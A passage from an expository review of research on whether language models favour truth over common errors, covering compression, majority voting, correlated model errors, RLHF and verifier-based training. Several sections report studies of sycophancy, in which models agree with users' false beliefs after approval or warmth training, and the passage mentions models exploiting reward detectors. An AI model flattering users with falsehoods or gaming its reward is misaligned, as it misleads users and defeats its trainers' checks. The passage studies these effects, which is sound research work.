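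The text can still contain evidence for the minority. Suppose 80 papers support theory A and 20 support theory B, but the 80 all analyse the same set of measurements, while the 20 rest on four independent sets. Suppose also that each set has an 80% chance of pointing to the correct theory. Someone who started out undecided and counted measurements instead of papers would have one set for A and four for B, which gives odds of

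$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{4-1} = 64 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of B. A predictor that has worked this out should still expect the next paper to support A, with a probability of 80%, if people go on writing as before. But it should expect a new, independent set of measurements to point to B, with a probability of about 79%. The same model could therefore give the majority's answer when asked for a conclusion and the minority's when asked to predict a result.

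To do this, a model would have to learn which papers share their data, and it would gain little from learning that if the corpus contains few new measurements. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, showing models the same table twice was enough to change their answers, which suggests that they are not good at discounting repetition.

TruthfulQA can't show whether a model can tell when most experts are wrong, because the experts are right on its questions. A fair test is hard to build because by the time someone knows that the minority was right, most experts have usually changed their minds and the later text reflects it. Researchers could test models on disputes that experts settled only after the models' training text ended. Until someone does this on a large scale, there is little reason to trust a model's answer when it agrees with most experts merely because they are the majority,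 and equally little reason to think the model could recognize when they are wrong.

### Truths nobody has written

Even a single wrong answer outnumbers a correct answer that never appears in the training text. Suppose only one web page gives the product of 48,317 and 2,906, and it misprints the correct answer, 140,409,202. A model that has learned to multiply from other products may still answer correctly, because learning the general rule lowers the loss on thousands of passages, while memorising the misprint lowers it on only one.

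This works only if the missing truth follows from something in the corpus, such as a rule or a pair of facts that nobody has combined. Even a very capable model can't infer a stranger's birthday if the corpus has no information about it. New scientific discoveries fall somewhere in between, and someone usually has to check the candidates a model proposes.

Misprints, unlike shared misconceptions, don't form a system. Whether that difference gives the truth an advantage of its own is a question about compression.

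### The argument from compression

A compression program can use a model's predictions to store a token that had probability $q$ in about $-\log_2 q$ bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one sixteenth takes 4. Reducing the log-loss therefore makes the compressed training text smaller.

According to the argument from compression, a model with limited room should learn the rules that produce correct answers rather than memorise mistakes, even if the mistakes are just as common. A few rules generate any number of correct answers, while each mistake has to be stored separately.

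Suppose a training text contains 1,000 problems, each with one correct solution and one mistake chosen at random from 16 possibilities. Once the model has the right rule, the correct solutions take almost no bits to encode, but the mistakes take 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits in total. If the wrong solutions all follow a single false rule instead, they also take almost no bits once the model has that rule. So even in theory, compression favours truth over random mistakes but not over a consistent falsehood that is equally simple.

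The argument also has a gap for scattered mistakes. A compressed file has to reproduce the wrong solutions too. If half of the solutions are wrong, the file is smallest when the model gives wrong solutions half the probability, however many bits it takes to describe them. The truth can be stored more compactly, but that doesn't make it more frequent. Compression could give the truth an advantage only in a model that falls short of this optimum, as every real model does, and only experiments can show how large that advantage is.

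### Random errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov designed his experiments to test this argument, training small models on maths problems that were each solved once correctly and once wrongly. A random error might be simplifying $6x+15-4x$ to $2x+11$ instead of $2x+15$. A consistent false rule might be $a(b+c)=ab+c$, applied to every problem of that type.

Counting every possible error, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the competing errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent rule (49.3% for solutions of equal length). A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would assign it 50%. The difference between random and consistent errors persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

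The difference was larger when the models had to solve problems themselves, always choosing the most likely token. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of them after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. This gap could be because random errors divide the probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer is more often the most likely one.

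### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference

Earlier experiments on contradictory training data mostly compared the correct answer with one error at a time, which makes even a model that only matches frequencies seem to prefer the truth. If half the answers are correct and the other half are spread evenly over $N$ errors, the correct answer's share in such a comparison is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/(2N)}=\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

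This is 50% for one possible error, 67% for two and 91% for ten. If the researcher only counts which answer is more probable, the correct one wins every time with two or more possible errors.

Krestnikov's own early results had this problem. He trained his smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, on several false rules, picking one at random for each problem. When he raised the number of rules from one to two, the correct solution won 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. He took this as strong evidence for compression, because a corpus that keeps switching rules is harder to describe. But the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, it won 90% of comparisons but held only 38.7% of the probability.

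He tried again with a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to the product, and varied the length of the table. A longer table makes the false rule longer to describe, so if models preferred rules with shorter descriptions, lengthening the table should have favored the correct answer. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% with one table entry to 71.8% with 64. But its share against all the wrong answers that the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

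Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. He also withdrew two other claims from the first version of his paper. One was that models of every size prefer the truth, which is not true below 86 million parameters on his main corpus. The other was that consistent errors do slightly better than the truth because they are simpler. But the wrong solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

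### When wrong solutions are in the majority

All of these corpora had one wrong solution for each correct one. Krestnikov also trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora with more random errors per problem:

| Random errors per correct solution | Share if the model matched frequencies | Measured share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

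With four errors per problem, 80% of the solutions in the corpus are wrong, yet the correct one gets 36.1% of the probability. The other 63.9% is usually divided among at least four errors, so the correct solution will often still be the most probable. Each error usually appears only once, as the correct solution does, so no single error usually outnumbers it. Krestnikov concludes only that extra noise doesn't shrink the model's preference for the correct solution. On problems where all solutions had the same length, the correct solution's probability exceeded its frequency in the corpus by 7 to 11 points.

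When a consistent false rule appears in more of the training solutions than the correct rule, the model follows the majority. With the false rule in 60% of the solutions, the wrong solution won 72% of comparisons with the correct one. It won 85% with the false rule in 70% of the solutions, and 90% with it in 80%. Each problem here has only one possible wrong solution, so comparing pairs doesn't inflate these numbers. If a model matched the training frequencies perfectly, the more common solution would win almost every comparison, so these results don't show that the model exaggerates the majority view. They come only from the smallest model.

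The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict which wrong answer it will see. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of ten numbers the false rule added. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could partly learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% when the error was random.

This result fits a weak form of the compression argument, in which truth has a slight advantage over errors that a model can't predict, but it doesn't prove it. The two corpora contained different problems, and the lower share may reflect less certainty about the correct arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false rule. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected.

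### Falsehoods that have to fit other facts

A defender of the compression argument can reply that real falsehoods aren't as self-contained as a made-up rule of algebra. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat has to explain time zones, lunar eclipses and the length of flights in the southern hemisphere, and each explanation needs its own exception. On this view, a falsehood can be simple and consistent on its own subject and still take a lot of the model's capacity once the model has to predict everything connected with it.

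Krestnikov added checks from another area of mathematics to the problems with a consistent false rule, so that the false answers had consequences elsewhere in the text. The correct solution then won 71% of comparisons in the smallest model, up from 47%, and 61% at 86 million parameters, up from 51%. He measured this only by comparing pairs, which had given him misleading results before, so the true effect could be much smaller.

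If the effect is real, it would help most with misconceptions about subjects that are connected to many others in the training text. It would do little in the Harrow Bridge case, since hardly anything else in the corpus depends on who designed the bridge. It could help an expert minority, but only where the majority's theory leads to wrong predictions about the training text.

It is unclear how far these findings extend beyond small models and mathematics. The share has an exact neutral value only if a researcher can list every possible error, which is rarely feasible for ordinary prose. Krestnikov tested Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced names consistently, for example by changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models did not prefer the originals, which won 46% to 49% of comparisons. When he replaced names randomly, there were too many possible errors to measure a preference. Even the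 preference for correct answers over random errors may depend on the type of network, because a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters barely showed it, at 51.2%.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from text on every subject. That text includes false systems much richer than a wrong rule for brackets. Astrology, for example, has its own textbooks, technical terms and worked examples, and it is consistent enough for a model to predict what an astrologer will write. It is still an open question whether models favor astronomy over such a system when the training text contains both.

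## When the correct answer is outvoted among samples and models

A common way to get a more reliable answer from a language model is to ask it the same question many times and take a vote. A program samples, say, 25 replies, groups them by their final answer and returns the most common one. Researchers call this majority voting or self-consistency, though the winning answer doesn't need a majority.

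Voting pools all the wordings of an answer and all the chains of reasoning that lead to it, so it avoids the low-temperature error in the original Harrow Bridge example, where the likeliest single wording named the contractor, Tom Reed, instead of the designer, Edith Marlow. But as the jury theorem implies, with enough samples the model's most probable answer is almost certain to win, whether or not it is correct. A single reply names Marlow 55% of the time. A vote of 25 replies names her 69% of the time, a vote of 101 names her 84%, and a vote of 1,001 more than 99.9%. If 55% of replies had named Reed instead, votes of these sizes would have been right 31%, 16% and less than 0.1% of the time.

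*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) considers questions with $M$ possible answers. If the correct answer is more probable than every rival by at least $\theta$, the probability that a vote of $n$ independent samples fails to choose it is at most $(M-1)e^{-n\theta^2/2}$. The proof also holds when a wrong answer leads. In the earlier example, where a shared misconception had a probability of 35% and the correct answer 20%, a vote of 1,000 samples returns the misconception at least 99.98% of the time.

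### How much a correlated vote is worth

Extra voters help less when they tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. Let $p$ be the chance that a vote is right, averaged over many questions. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between any two votes being right, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. The share of correct votes among $n$ voters then has a variance of

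$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\gamma\bigr).$$

Both Aksu and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) use this formula to explain why large panels disappoint. Independent votes have a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so $n$ correlated votes vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.5$, 25 voters are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that number above 2. At $\gamma=0.1$ the limit is 10.

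This also applies to repeated samples from one model. The samples are independent once the question is fixed, but they are correlated across questions, because when one sample gets a question right, the others are likely to get it right too.

The effective number of voters measures how much the vote varies, not how often it is right. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Model B is always right on a quarter of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. Single replies from either model are right 70% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 1/7 for both, so any number of replies from either model is equivalent to at most seven independent voters. Yet a very large vote gets 75% of the questions right with model A and all of them right with model B, because model B is more likely to be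 right than wrong on every question. Aksu proves that, as the number of voters grows without limit, the error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates this remaining error for models whose mistakes depend partly on a shared factor that follows a bell curve. When each model is right 70% of the time and the shared factor accounts for half the variation, the paper's formula implies that even an unlimited panel is wrong on about 23% of questions. If the factor accounts for a tenth, the panel is wrong on about 5%.

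### Shared mistakes across models

Asking different models instead of one should reduce the correlation between errors, but doesn't eliminate it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, two models that guessed at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed considerably more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement on errors was higher between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models could both give the correct answer and have it marked wrong.

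Choosing a diverse panel of models helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Two replies that take up much less space compressed together than apart have a lot of structure in common. After corrections for length, character mix, meaning and accuracy, pairs of models whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. By majority vote, panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for equally capable panels chosen at random.

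### Five voting rules without a verifier

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when there is no other way to check the answers. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of two-choice questions, covering facts (BoolQ), common sense (Com2Sense), expert knowledge (part of Humanity's Last Exam) and events after the models' training ended. They took 25 samples per question from each model at each of two temperatures, and also pooled the five models' replies into votes of 125.

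They compared five rules. One counts votes equally, one picks the reply with the highest stated confidence, and one weights votes by stated confidence. Another weights each vote by how popular the model expects it to be. The fifth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. None of them consistently beat the average single reply. The results on BoolQ at temperature 1 are typical:

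| Model | Average single reply | Equal votes | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 72.1% |

With only 100 questions, the voting scores have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 points either way, so even the largest gains here could be luck.

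On 35 two-option questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7% (2 right answers), far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is a case of models agreeing on wrong answers, but the sample is small. The exam's makers had also rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. With two options, that selects for questions where models favour the wrong one.

The forecasting questions are weaker evidence than they seem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat them as the clearest test because voting should succeed there if it can draw out hidden expertise. But single replies were right about half the time, about as often as random guesses would be. If no model has information about an event, voting can't supply it, whether or not the models' errors are correlated.

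The drop on Com2Sense is hard to explain. GPT-OSS-120B's single replies were right 65% of the time, but its majority votes were right only 41% of the time. For both figures to be correct, the votes must have been nearly even on many of the questions the majority got wrong. Close votes should often change when the temperature does, yet the winning answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases. Differences in how the researchers read or scored the replies may account for part of the drop.

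Across all four sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winner in 2.9% of cases, so more randomness did little to produce different answers.

Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance even when the question had no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, some pairs scored as high as 0.35. The scale already corrects for a model's overall preference for one letter, so these models must have responded in similar ways to particular strings, which shared knowledge of facts can't explain. This doesn't show that the same tendencies cause the models' shared factual errors, which could still come mostly from their training text.

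### Stated confidence

Models in these tests were mostly not more confident when they were right, which is what weighting votes by confidence relies on. Picking GPT-OSS-120B's most confident reply on Humanity's Last Exam gave 2.8% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for equal votes. On BoolQ, weighting by confidence raised the same model's score from 80% to 84%. Both differences are within the margin of error. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that stated confidence tracked how many other replies agreed nearly as closely as it tracked correctness. This is what we would expect if a misconception common in the training text leads a model to give the same wrong answer often and confidently.

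Models were also better at predicting which answer would win a vote than at judging whether that answer was correct. A model's predictions of other models' answers can therefore be useful even when it can't identify the true answer. The surprisingly popular rule is an attempt to use such predictions.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec and colleagues published the rule in 2017 as a way to find the truth when most people are wrong. In their best-known example, each person says whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicts what percentage of people will say yes. Many say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg.

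Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through it with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know about Harrisburg, but they also know that most people don't, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is

$$0.80\times 0.95+0.20\times 0.80=92\%.$$

Only 80% say "yes", fewer than predicted. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly selects it.

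The rule depends on a minority who know the right answer and know that most people will get it wrong. If nobody knows the answer, the gap between votes and predictions carries no information about the capital. The rule can also fail if the people who know assume that everyone else does too.

Repeated samples from one model are unlikely to include such a minority, because they all come from the same network with the same information. A group of different models could in principle include one, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found one among the five they tested.

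On Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the rule to pick the less surprising answer gave the right answer 80% of the time. With two options, the original rule must have been right about 20% of the time, which is better than 5.7% but much worse than chance. On the other sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance. If the gap favours the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, it is useful only to someone who already knows which kind of question they are asking.

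### A panel and its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes.

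That conclusion depends on what the vote is compared with. The fifteen models averaged 74.6%. The vote scored almost 10 points higher and beat eleven of them. It lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that were right less than 60% of the time. Voting is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but in this case a short test with known answers would have been more useful.

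At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer but that no voting rule can recover it. The figure is weak evidence for this, because with four options, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time ($1-0.75^{15}$).

### Where pooling helped

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results on mathematics. Four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered each problem once, and the most common answer won. On AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this method got 70.0% right, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 samples from one model.

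The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples of the same model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. By the formula for effective voters, four different models are therefore worth about 1.7 independent voters, and 32 samples of one model only about 1.4. This can't account for the whole gap of 27 points, because the other models may simply have been better at these problems. When Liu matched the members' accuracy and the number of replies, different models still beat one resampled model by 12.5 to 16.7 points, or about four or five problems out of 30. (All the scores are low for models of this class, including 46% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, so the size of the gain may not carry over to models running at full strength.)

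Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that pooling works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out the wrong answers. Liu's panel had no verifier, so pooling must have worked there for another reason. Most likely, models that get a hard maths problem wrong tend to give different answers, so a correct answer can win with two votes out of four. But on a yes-or-no question, all the models that are wrong give the same answer.

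Liu's formula separates these two effects. Let $a$ be the average accuracy of $M$ models and $\gamma$ the correlation between their errors. Let $s$ be the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. The chance that all of them agree on that answer is

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\gamma}-1.$$

The product is the chance that every model is wrong. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, with $\gamma=0.5$, it is about 12%. On a yes-or-no question $s=1$, so the panel is unanimous and wrong 12% of the time. If $s=0.5$, the panel is unanimous and wrong only 0.8% of the time. The models are all wrong just as often, but they usually disagree, which gives the user a warning.

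The measured rates fit this pattern. The four models all gave the same wrong answer on 0% of AIME problems, 0.4% of problems in MATH-500 (another maths set), 3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Some of the science errors came from following the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed a different one. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and Liu attributes the high rate there to wrong answers falling on the same option.

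How much a user should trust agreement therefore depends on the subject. Liu's panel was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. Its unanimous answers were right 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' work for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, warns that agreement is not proof, which matters much more for science than for routine maths.

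Even in mathematics, a model's wrong samples can converge on the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and found that the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong replies on MATH, depending on the model, and 20% to 63% on AIME. Voting also has diminishing returns. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more solutions in parallel from Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its accuracy on olympiad problems only up to a point.

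Pooling has also reduced errors on numerical estimates. In an experiment with eight estimation tasks, combining answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or several answers from one of them, cut the average percentage error by up to 37 points. Numbers have an advantage over names here, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. If the truth is $t$ and the estimates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have the average $\bar{x}$, then

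$$(\bar{x}-t)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-t)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, so by this measure averaging is never worse than a typical estimate. Suppose the true value is 100 and three models output 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, which is closer than any of them. If they output 120, 125 and 130, the average is 125, and pooling barely helps because all three estimates are too high. Averaging doesn't work for answers that are names, such as Philadelphia and Harrisburg.

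The models' stated uncertainty was somewhat more useful on these tasks than on the yes-or-no questions. When a model gave a wider range around its estimate, its error tended to be larger, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.57.

These studies seem to conflict mostly because their questions and comparisons differ. Pooling did well when errors could scatter or cancel out and the models were broadly similar in strength. It did badly when there were only two possible answers, when no model had the information, or when it was compared with the best member of an uneven panel. Liu also found that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members' strengths are very unequal.

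### Overriding a vote

A vote can be wrong even when some of the samples are right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition maths questions to three open reasoning models and took votes of 16 samples. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 samples in 43% of cases, so a better method of choosing among the samples could have corrected at most that share of the errors.

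Recognising when the minority is right is difficult. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those cases. The researchers calculated that always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that read the whole debate, corrected 70 wrong votes but changed 94 correct ones to wrong answers.

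A small classifier did better using mainly features of the debate, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning. It corrected 39 wrong votes and overturned 9 correct ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. He and colleagues set its threshold for overturning a vote separately for each benchmark, using the same questions they scored it on. With a single threshold for all benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

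Ma and Zhang tried three ways of getting new evidence. In each, they overrode the vote only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model changed very little. When the original vote was wrong, five or more of the eight further attempts repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time.

They also asked the models to write programs that computed the answer, and ran them. When at least five of the eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, using that answer instead corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 questions and overturned 0.7 correct ones. With a threshold of six, it corrected 2.6 and overturned no correct votes. In an earlier version of the experiment, running one model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their output never overturned a vote. This suggests that running the programs provided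 information the model didn't have, though the result rests on only five questions. A program that runs without errors can also give a wrong answer because it solves the wrong problem.

At the lower thresholds, reasoning by a stronger model corrected more votes than programs did, but the weaker model then contributed little. The weakest model scored 69.6% by its own vote and 83.6% with help from the strongest model, which scored 84.2% alone.

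A check that doesn't depend on how common an answer is can help pick out the correct answer even when it is outnumbered. Aksu shows that if a verifier accepts correct answers with probability $\beta$ and wrong ones with probability $\alpha$, and its mistakes are independent of the model's, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $\beta/\alpha$. If 20% of samples are correct, the odds are 1 to 4. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones raises them to 9 to 4, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time, even if every wrong sample gives the same answer. Passing a second independent check of the same quality raises this to 95%.

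Drawing more samples until one passes doesn't raise accuracy above 69%, because the verifier still accepts a tenth of the wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that such false acceptances cap accuracy no matter how much computing power is used. The cap is lower if the verifier tends to make the same errors as the model, as another language model may.

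## Training on human approval and training on checked answers

Developers can use a check on answers during training, as well as to filter what a model has already written. Replies that pass then become more common, and the model's most probable answer can change. Post-training mostly relies on two signals. One is human approval, where people say which of two replies they prefer, and the other is a verifier, such as a proof checker or a key of known answers. Both shift a model away from the frequencies in its training text, towards replies people prefer in the first case and answers that pass the check in the second.

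### How ratings become a reward

People can't rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers train another network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual version, each reply $y$ has a score $r(y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

If raters prefer one reply to another 60% of the time, the scores that fit their choices differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier distribution $P_0$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which the new probability of a reply is proportional to

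$$P_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much a high score counts against the penalty.

Suppose a user writes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and 30% of the model's replies initially agree. If raters prefer a correction to an agreeing reply 60% of the time, training with $\beta=5$ cuts agreement to 5%, even though the myth is common in the corpus. If they instead prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, agreement rises to 76%. Raters who recognize a common falsehood can therefore train the model to repeat it less often, but a slight preference for agreeable replies can make the model much more sycophantic.

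Raters might favour agreement for at least two reasons. An agreeing reply can feel kinder, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the reply is correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, though they haven't tested this.

Counting how often raters prefer agreement isn't enough to predict the outcome, because the strength of each preference matters too. Suppose raters favour the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 in nine-tenths of the comparisons, and favour the correction by 95 to 5 in the rest. The average difference in score is

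$$0.9\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx -0.11,$$

so the correction gets the higher score on average, despite losing most of the comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score replies higher for agreeing with a user's mistake or for correcting it. They took factual questions from TruthfulQA and other benchmarks and added a wrong belief from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The ratings used to train these models therefore favour the truth on most questions, though not on a large minority.

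Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement with false beliefs from rising, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that agree. They haven't tried this in training. It would need a detector for such agreement, including the implicit kind, and a model trained on this reward might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Training a model to sound warm

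A model can become more sycophantic even when nobody rates its replies. In a study published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained the models to imitate the results. Then they compared the warm and original versions on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories:

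| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

On questions without additions, error rates rose most in medicine (8.6 points) and on TruthfulQA (8.4), and least on trivia (4.9). The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average for questions without additions.

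The researchers ruled out several other explanations. When they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models had not simply become less capable either, since their scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

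Nothing in this training rewarded agreement, and GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warm language tends to appear where people avoid contradicting each other. If so, training a model to write warmly also makes it more likely to avoid contradicting the user, much as a source label changed what CTRL wrote about knives. This would be a case of prediction making a model less truthful after the base model was finished. The study can't show how large the effect is in commercial chatbots, whose developers may use more elaborate training to prevent it.

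### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

One attempted remedy bases the reward on the "surprisingly popular" rule. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion. For each question the model wrote 64 replies, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". A reply received a higher reward if its answer was more common than the replies had predicted, and also if its own prediction was accurate.

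For example, suppose 30% of the replies are "false", but every reply included a prediction that only 15% would be. The part of the reward that depends on the answer is then $\ln(0.30/0.15)\approx 0.69$ for "false" and $\ln(0.70/0.85)\approx -0.19$ for "true". Training makes "false" more common, although most replies were "true", and never uses the correct answer.

Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions. Afterwards it did so on 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The test had only 100 questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version once. In a run with another model, Phi-3, the model ended up giving the same answer every time.

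Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used polling rules of this kind to pick answers and found no consistent effect on accuracy. The results probably differ because SmolLM3 often had the right answer and abandoned it when a user disagreed. In theory, the reward recovers the model's own belief, so it offers no protection against a misconception the model learned from its corpus. It doesn't fully protect honesty either, because a group of replies that all stated the opposite of what the model believes would earn the same reward. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly truthful.

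### Reinforcement learning with a verifier, step by step

A verifier brings in information that neither the corpus nor the raters need to have. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a maths question in 5% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 60%, with the rest scattered. A large vote would return the wrong answer practically every time. A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) treats the question differently:

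1. The model writes a group of replies, say eight.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one reply out of eight is right, it gets a value of +2.65 and each wrong reply gets −0.38.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in replies with positive values become more probable and those in replies with negative values less probable.
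5. It repeats this with many other questions, and usually returns to the same question later.

The popularity of the wrong answer earns it nothing at step 2. Five wrong replies that agree get the same zero as five that differ. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the ideal result if the model could learn from every possible reply at once. A correct share that starts at $w$ becomes

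$$\frac{we^{\beta}}{we^{\beta}+1-w}.$$

This is the earlier formula for ratings with $r=1$ for correct replies and $r=0$ for all others. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^\beta$, so any share above zero can grow:

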